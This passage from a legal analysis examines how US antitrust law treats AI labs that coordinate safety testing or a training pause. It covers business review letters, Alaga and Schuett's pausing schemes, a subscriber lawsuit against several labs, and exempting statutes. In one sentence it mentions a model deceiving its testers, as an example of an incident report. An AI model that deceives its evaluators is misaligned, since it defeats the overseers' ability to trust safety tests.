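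The best reply is that the rule of reason allows some restrictions that serve a legitimate joint project. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), American universities had limited how many college football games could be televised. A limit on output is usually per se illegal, but the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because sports teams cannot offer a competition without agreeing on some rules. The universities still lost because they could not show that the sport needed this limit.

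A federal appeals court took a similar approach in *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), a dispute between two retailers that had built a store together and agreed not to sell some of each other's goods. Felstead quotes Judge Easterbrook's view that the rule of reason is "the norm" when firms combine their efforts and become more productive.

Lawyers call a restriction ancillary if it is part of a wider project and reasonably necessary to it. A promise not to release a model while an outside tester spends three weeks examining it might qualify, because the results would otherwise come too late to protect anyone. A promise to stop training until a danger has passed is harder to defend as ancillary, because the testing could go ahead without it.

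Labs could also argue that customers want safe models, so a pause improves quality. But the Supreme Court rejected a quality argument too in *Professional Engineers*, and many of the people a pause might protect are not customers. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the victims might never have bought anything from the lab. The rule of reason compares effects on competition, so it is unclear how a court would count their safety.

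### Four versions of a pause

Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most practical and useful safety measure available. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out the best-known design. Developers would have their models tested for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model failed, its developer would stop training it, stop work on similar models and withhold related research. Other developers would learn of the failure and do the same. They would all resume work only after an investigation, once they had met certain safety thresholds.

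Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of this scheme, which differ in what makes the labs pause. Felstead analyses each under antitrust law.

**Voluntary pausing.** Labs make no commitments, although the public may pressure them to stop. This raises little concern because Section 1 requires an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors does not prove one. The labs would lose this protection if they privately assured each other that they would all stop.

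In a **pausing agreement**, labs agree by contract to have a third party test their models, to tell each other about failures and to pause when a model fails. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat this as an output restriction and condemn it as per se illegal. The labs could ask for the rule of reason, arguing that courts have little experience with such contracts, but they would still have to overcome *Professional Engineers*.

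**A shared auditor.** Each lab signs its own contract with the same auditor, promising to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another lab's model has failed. Felstead is concerned about the second promise because it lets one company's test result reduce another company's output. An independent auditor with objective criteria would give the labs a plausible argument for the rule of reason. Separate contracts would not by themselves protect the labs, because courts can find a single conspiracy when competitors each sign with the same intermediary knowing that the others will too. It would be much safer for each lab to promise only to pause its own failed model, but the pause would then no longer be coordinated.

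Labs do not violate antitrust law if they stop because a law or regulation orders them to. They can also campaign together for such a law. In its letter to medical suppliers, the Department of Justice explained that courts protect joint efforts to persuade the government to act, even when the resulting policy harms competition.

OpenAI's Assist Clause is closest to a pausing agreement. Felstead argues that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting a rival's project would presumably require the rival's consent. The two companies might then have an agreement to restrict output. The clause leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so OpenAI would have little to show the Division until it had drafted one.

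### Pauses under government direction

The pandemic letters suggest an option between a private contract and a legal requirement. McKesson and four other medical supply distributors asked to work together to get protective equipment and medicines to the places that needed them most. The Federal Emergency Management Agency would direct most of this work. The distributors promised not to raise prices or reduce output, to give sensitive information only to the government where they reasonably could, and to end the collaboration after the emergency.

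The Department of Justice cleared the plan. It explained that courts extend the government's antitrust immunity to private companies if an agreement with a federal agency, or a clearly defined federal policy, compels their conduct and an agency supervises it.

Six weeks later the Division applied the same test to the pork producers' plan, which removed products from the market. The National Pork Producers Council wanted to help the Department of Agriculture arrange for farmers to kill hogs they could not sell because the animals had grown too large for the packing plants' equipment. The Department of Justice (2020) did not object, because the government would direct and supervise the work and each farmer would decide alone how many hogs to kill. It warned that it would have "serious concerns" if coordination among companies restricted output.

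The hog arrangement is the closest precedent for a pause, but it isn't very close. Nobody would buy the hogs, whereas customers would want the models that labs held back. The farmers also made no promises to each other about hog numbers. A federal agency that wanted a similar arrangement for AI would need a defined policy on when labs must stop and staff who could supervise them, because encouragement from officials would not be enough.

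### An invented example

Suppose three labs with 75 per cent of US revenue from advanced AI models ask the Division about two plans. Under plan (a), an independent company would test each lab's unreleased models, using tests that all three had contributed. Under plan (b), the labs would sign a contract requiring all three to stop training models at or above a certain capability level whenever one model failed testing. The example is invented, and the answers are predictions based on the law and the letters above.

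| | (a) Third-party testing | (b) Contract to stop training |
|---|---|---|
| Facts to disclose | The draft contract with the tester; a sample report; who at each lab would read it; how long before launch the tests take place; all competitors and their market shares | The draft contract; the definition of failure; what work must stop and for how long; who can end the pause; business plans and sales forecasts for the affected models |
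| Safeguards to offer | Only the tester handles rivals' models; each lab sees full results for its own models and a short summary of dangers found in others; no launch dates, prices or training methods; smaller developers can join on equal terms; each lab decides alone about release | Outside experts set a narrow test; the pause has a short time limit; existing products stay on sale; labs do not discuss commercial effects; a federal agency directs and supervises the pause |
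| Closest precedents | The Electric Power Research Institute and CyberPoint letters | The pork producers' letter, but only if an agency directs the pause |
| Likely answer | The Division does not presently intend to sue | The Division declines to state its intentions, or warns that it will sue |

The labs' large market share would attract attention and would have put them well outside the old safety zones. It should not prevent a favourable answer on testing, since the Electric Power Research Institute's programme received one even though it was open to every company in the energy industry. The Division would probably spend more time on the summaries that rivals receive. A warning that a model can help users find software flaws may be harmless on its own, but if such a warning arrives shortly before every launch, its timing reveals the launch date. The tester could avoid this by reporting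 its combined findings at fixed intervals, with an exception for urgent dangers.

The safeguards for plan (b) would make the pause shorter and fairer, but the labs would still be agreeing to produce less. If the Division considered the contract per se illegal, it would not need to weigh those safeguards. The business plans could also hurt the request. One lab might have forecast higher sales if a rival had to stop, or all three might have noted how much they would save on computing.

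The labs would do better to submit plan (a) alone, so that objections to the pause do not delay an answer on testing. They could replace plan (b) with individual stopping rules, under which each lab would decide for itself when to stop training. The tester would report a serious failure to that lab and to a federal agency. The agency would decide whether other labs should stop too, if Congress had given it the power to order a pause.

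## What risks would remain after a favourable letter?

A favourable business review letter would make a suit by the Antitrust Division unlikely while its leaders kept the same view, but others could still sue. For AI labs, the most immediate risk is private litigation. Four subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down, and a letter would not have prevented that suit.

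### What a "present intention" is worth

In *United States v. Grinnell* (1962), a federal court in Rhode Island refused to treat a "present intention not to take action" as future immunity, in a passage that Felstead quotes. The government was suing several companies that sold fire and burglar alarm services, and it later won most of the case in the Supreme Court.

A letter can also lose value without a lawsuit, as one did for the IEEE, an engineering association whose standards include Wi-Fi. In 2015 it proposed a policy for companies whose patents are essential to its standards. The policy restricted when those companies could seek court orders against manufacturers and recommended ways to calculate a reasonable royalty. The Division said it did not intend to sue and that the policy might help competition.

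In September 2020, under a different administration, the Division wrote to the IEEE again. It said that parts of its 2015 analysis were out of date and that people had misread the first letter as an endorsement, and it urged the IEEE to reconsider the policy. In April 2021, after another change of administration, the Justice Department reclassified the 2020 letter from a business review to advocacy.

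The 2015 letter held in the narrow sense that the Division never sued the IEEE. A lab that had delayed a model because of a letter would be worse off than the IEEE after a similar reversal, since it could not recover the lost time.

Other possible plaintiffs need not follow the Division. Morrison Foerster notes that a letter does not bind courts or private litigants. The FTC, state attorneys general and foreign authorities also make their own decisions. If the Division sues and wins a final judgment, private plaintiffs can generally use it as prima facie evidence against the same defendants, but a decision not to sue gives defendants nothing comparable.

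A judge could still find a letter persuasive. Under the rule of reason, the Division's explanation of why a testing plan would leave competition intact might help the labs. But the Division relies heavily on facts that the applicants supply, and no opponent has cross-examined the applicants. A letter would help even less with a coordinated pause, because a judge who considered the pause per se illegal would not weigh its effects on competition.

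A favourable letter protects most strongly against prosecution. The Division reports that it has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had cleared after full disclosure. That record matters greatly to executives, who can go to prison for per se offences, but it would not help a lab that left a side understanding out of its request.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four paying subscribers filed the first antitrust case over an AI slowdown, *Buist v. Anthropic*, on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide. They sue only under Section 1 and seek triple damages and an injunction.

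In the lawsuit described by Levine (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, the plaintiffs allege an agreement in which an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic was the offer and replies from other AI leaders were the acceptances. The essay, from the morning of 12 September, called for "industry-wide coordination" to limit the rate of AI progress. About an hour later, Elon Musk reposted the proposal and wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman also endorsed it and promised that OpenAI would carry out its first step. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward.

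In July, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives met regularly in private after that. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the three companies had been working together for several weeks.

According to Stan, the plaintiffs rely on press reports and public statements by named executives, and the complaint contains no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. They also use the waiver request as evidence, arguing that Amodei would not have asked for a waiver unless he recognised the plan as coordination between competitors. In their view, Altman's decision not to wait for an exemption then shows intent.

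The alleged harm is unusual too, because subscription prices did not rise. According to Levine, the plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for access to the best models and for steady improvements. If the companies agree to improve their models more slowly, a subscriber pays the same monthly fee for less than competition would have provided. The plaintiffs call this a quality-adjusted overcharge.

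The plaintiffs concede a difficulty with this theory of harm. Development cycles last for months, so an agreement made in September would not yet have affected the models on sale. A court would also have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement. The claim for an injunction is less vulnerable, because a plaintiff can seek one to prevent a threatened injury.

The plaintiffs must also show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an antitrust complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest one, and that parallel conduct alone is not enough. Praising a rival's essay does not amount to promising to slow down. Altman's remark about not waiting is also weaker evidence of an agreement when read in context. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes him welcoming a federal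 framework for "consistent safety requirements" and saying that OpenAI could start "providing this confidence" without an exemption. That sounds more like a commitment on safety checks than on the pace of development.

The July statement may not help the plaintiffs much, because its signatories asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), and courts generally protect joint appeals to government. The meetings are probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, though Lehane's confirmation does not establish that anyone discussed slowing down. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, since it was not among the July signatories or the three companies Lehane mentioned.

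Even a weak claim can be expensive to defend, because if the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents about the meetings and question the people who attended. Each participant in an illegal agreement is also liable for all of the tripled damages, including losses on the other participants' sales.

Levine reported that, as of 3 October, the plaintiffs had served all four companies but none had responded. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court scheduled a first case conference for 23 December. No court had certified a class or ruled on any of the allegations.

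### What an earlier letter would have changed

According to Stan, the plaintiffs point out that no waiver exists, Congress has enacted no exemption, and no agency has compelled the companies' conduct. A business review letter would not have changed any of this.

Requesting a letter might have changed the evidence, partly to the labs' disadvantage. At present, the labs can deny that they agreed to anything. Labs that request a letter must give the Division complete copies of the relevant contracts, and the Division publishes the request. If the labs then signed and carried out the contracts, the plaintiffs would have little trouble proving an agreement, and to win, the labs would have to argue that it was reasonable. Giving up the denial to get a letter would be a good trade for a plan to test models, which the labs could probably defend, but a poor one for a coordinated pause.

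An earlier request would also have made the labs look more careful. The *Buist* plaintiffs emphasise that the companies knew about the legal risk and went ahead. That argument would be harder to make against labs that had described a specific plan to the Division, waited for an answer and followed it. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a lab slowing down on its own, and according to Fortune, they do not object to the companies asking for an exemption.

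The labs may now have trouble calling a common slowdown "proposed" conduct. If three of them had been working together for several weeks by mid-September, that work was ongoing conduct, which the Division usually declines to review. It made an exception for Eli Lilly and other drug companies during the pandemic, but it may not make another for the labs.

The labs could still ask about something new, such as an unsigned written plan to test unreleased models. To keep the request clearly about future conduct, they would have to delay that work until they had an answer. The letter would not cover the September statements or any earlier meetings, and the *Buist* plaintiffs could continue their case.

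The pending *Buist* suit would not automatically disqualify the labs from seeking an FTC advisory opinion, because it is a private case and the FTC's usual bar concerns government proceedings. Either agency might still prefer to wait for the court.

### The costs of asking

A request could expose a lab's legal advice and trade secrets as well as the plan itself. The Division's faster track requires labs to submit business plans and any document that discusses whether the arrangement is legal. A lab that handed over its lawyers' advice could lose the right to withhold it from private plaintiffs. In 2012 the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the *Buist* court refused to let companies share privileged documents with the government while withholding them from other opponents. The labs can limit this risk by asking the Division in advance to accept a request without privileged material.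 They can also ask it to keep trade secrets out of the public file. A narrow plan run by an independent tester would require less disclosure.

Publicity would alert rivals and plaintiffs to the arrangement, but it would also help smaller developers that wanted to join learn about it. A public request would partly ease the suspicion that leading labs are making private deals to protect themselves. The labs would probably find a request most useful for a plan they were already willing to publish.

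A refusal could also draw an investigation. Withdrawing the request first does not remove this risk, because the Division may keep and use what it has received. But the agencies do not investigate merely because competitors work together, as Felstead points out, so the risk depends on the plan. A refusal to clear joint testing might lead only to a few questions. The risk would be greater after a refusal to clear a contract to stop training, because the Division would have a written description of a possible output restriction on file.

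Delay is a particular problem for AI labs because a model described in their request may be obsolete before they receive an answer. Morrison Foerster warns that the Division may take half a year, ask for more information and then decide not to give guidance. Labs can partly avoid this problem by describing a procedure that applies to any future model, with fixed rules on who tests it and who sees the results. If they later changed those rules, they might need another letter.

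The Division may not have enough experienced people to answer quickly. *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant*, a Law360 article, reports that the Division's former chief said, months before leaving, that job applicants no longer needed the substantial record the Division used to require. The former chief presented this as good news for young lawyers. Hesitant staff might take longer over an AI request, or prefer to decline it, because no earlier letter deals with the same facts. Labs could make the review easier by submitting a small plan that closely resembles the cybersecurity exchanges the Division has already cleared.

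Political risks are harder to plan for. Fortune reports that officials have described the labs' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", and that President Trump has rejected calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". A request for a pause would face the same hostility. A lab with good political connections might have the opposite problem, because a new administration could withdraw a letter that looked like a favour. Labs can reduce this risk by giving the Division evidence that would also convince different leaders.

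Despite these drawbacks, a letter seems worth seeking for joint tests of unreleased models, where the labs need to exchange sensitive information and have a fair chance of approval. A letter is harder to justify for simple incident reports, which labs could probably share safely without one.

### What other legal instruments would add

Some other instruments protect companies against private plaintiffs, which a business review letter cannot do.

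| Instrument | Effect on private suits | Use for a coordinated pause |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | None | Could state only the Division's intention |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Guarantees the rule of reason; can limit damages to actual losses | Does not cover output restrictions |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Exempts covered exchanges from antitrust liability | None |
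| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Provides a defence for conduct under an approved agreement | Possible, with government approval and supervision |
| Draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act | Would exempt exchanges of information and assistance | Doubtful |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is the most practical addition for joint testing. Labs do not need approval, but if they notify the DOJ and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a plaintiff who later wins can recover only actual damages, plus interest and legal costs. The act also covers claims under state laws that resemble federal antitrust law. Labs could both notify the agencies of a testing venture and ask for a business review letter, which would reduce the risk from private plaintiffs and the Division.

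Felstead notes that the rule-of-reason guarantee applies to people making or performing a contract, so an informal understanding may not qualify. The act excludes agreements that restrict how participants market or provide their products. It also excludes most limits on a participant's other research, which would be a problem for labs that promised to stop training their own models.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gives stronger protection to a narrower range of activity. Under the act, companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange technical information about cyber threats, or help each other deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes. This would probably cover a report that hackers had tried to steal a model, but probably not a report that a model had deceived its testers, unless it involved a threat to a computer system. The act does not permit price fixing, market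 allocation or exchanges about future competitive plans.

Congress also made this protection temporary. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, but Congress revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. Labs can rely on it for exchanges after that date only if Congress renews it again.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act comes closest to the "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" that Amodei requested, as quoted in Fortune. Companies that follow a voluntary agreement approved by the President or a presidential delegate have a defence against federal antitrust claims and similar state ones. The government used the section during the pandemic for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies. Unlike much of the act, section 708 has no expiry date.

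Amodei thought that the government would not need to take part in the labs' conversations, but section 708 requires official supervision. The Attorney General must also find, after consulting the chair of the FTC, that no arrangement with smaller anticompetitive effects could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Labs might satisfy that test for urgent work on a model that threatened critical infrastructure. They would find it harder to satisfy for a general slowdown, which would also need the support of an administration that has criticised the idea.

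The Law Reform Institute's draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act would avoid the need for case-by-case approval. Its exemption for exchanges of "information or assistance", which Felstead quotes, would clearly cover incident reports and much joint testing, including work outside the cybersecurity law. A promise to stop training is neither information nor, on an ordinary reading, assistance, so labs that wanted protection for a coordinated pause would need Congress to add it expressly. If the draft were enacted, subscribers like those in *Buist* could not recover damages for an exchange it covered.
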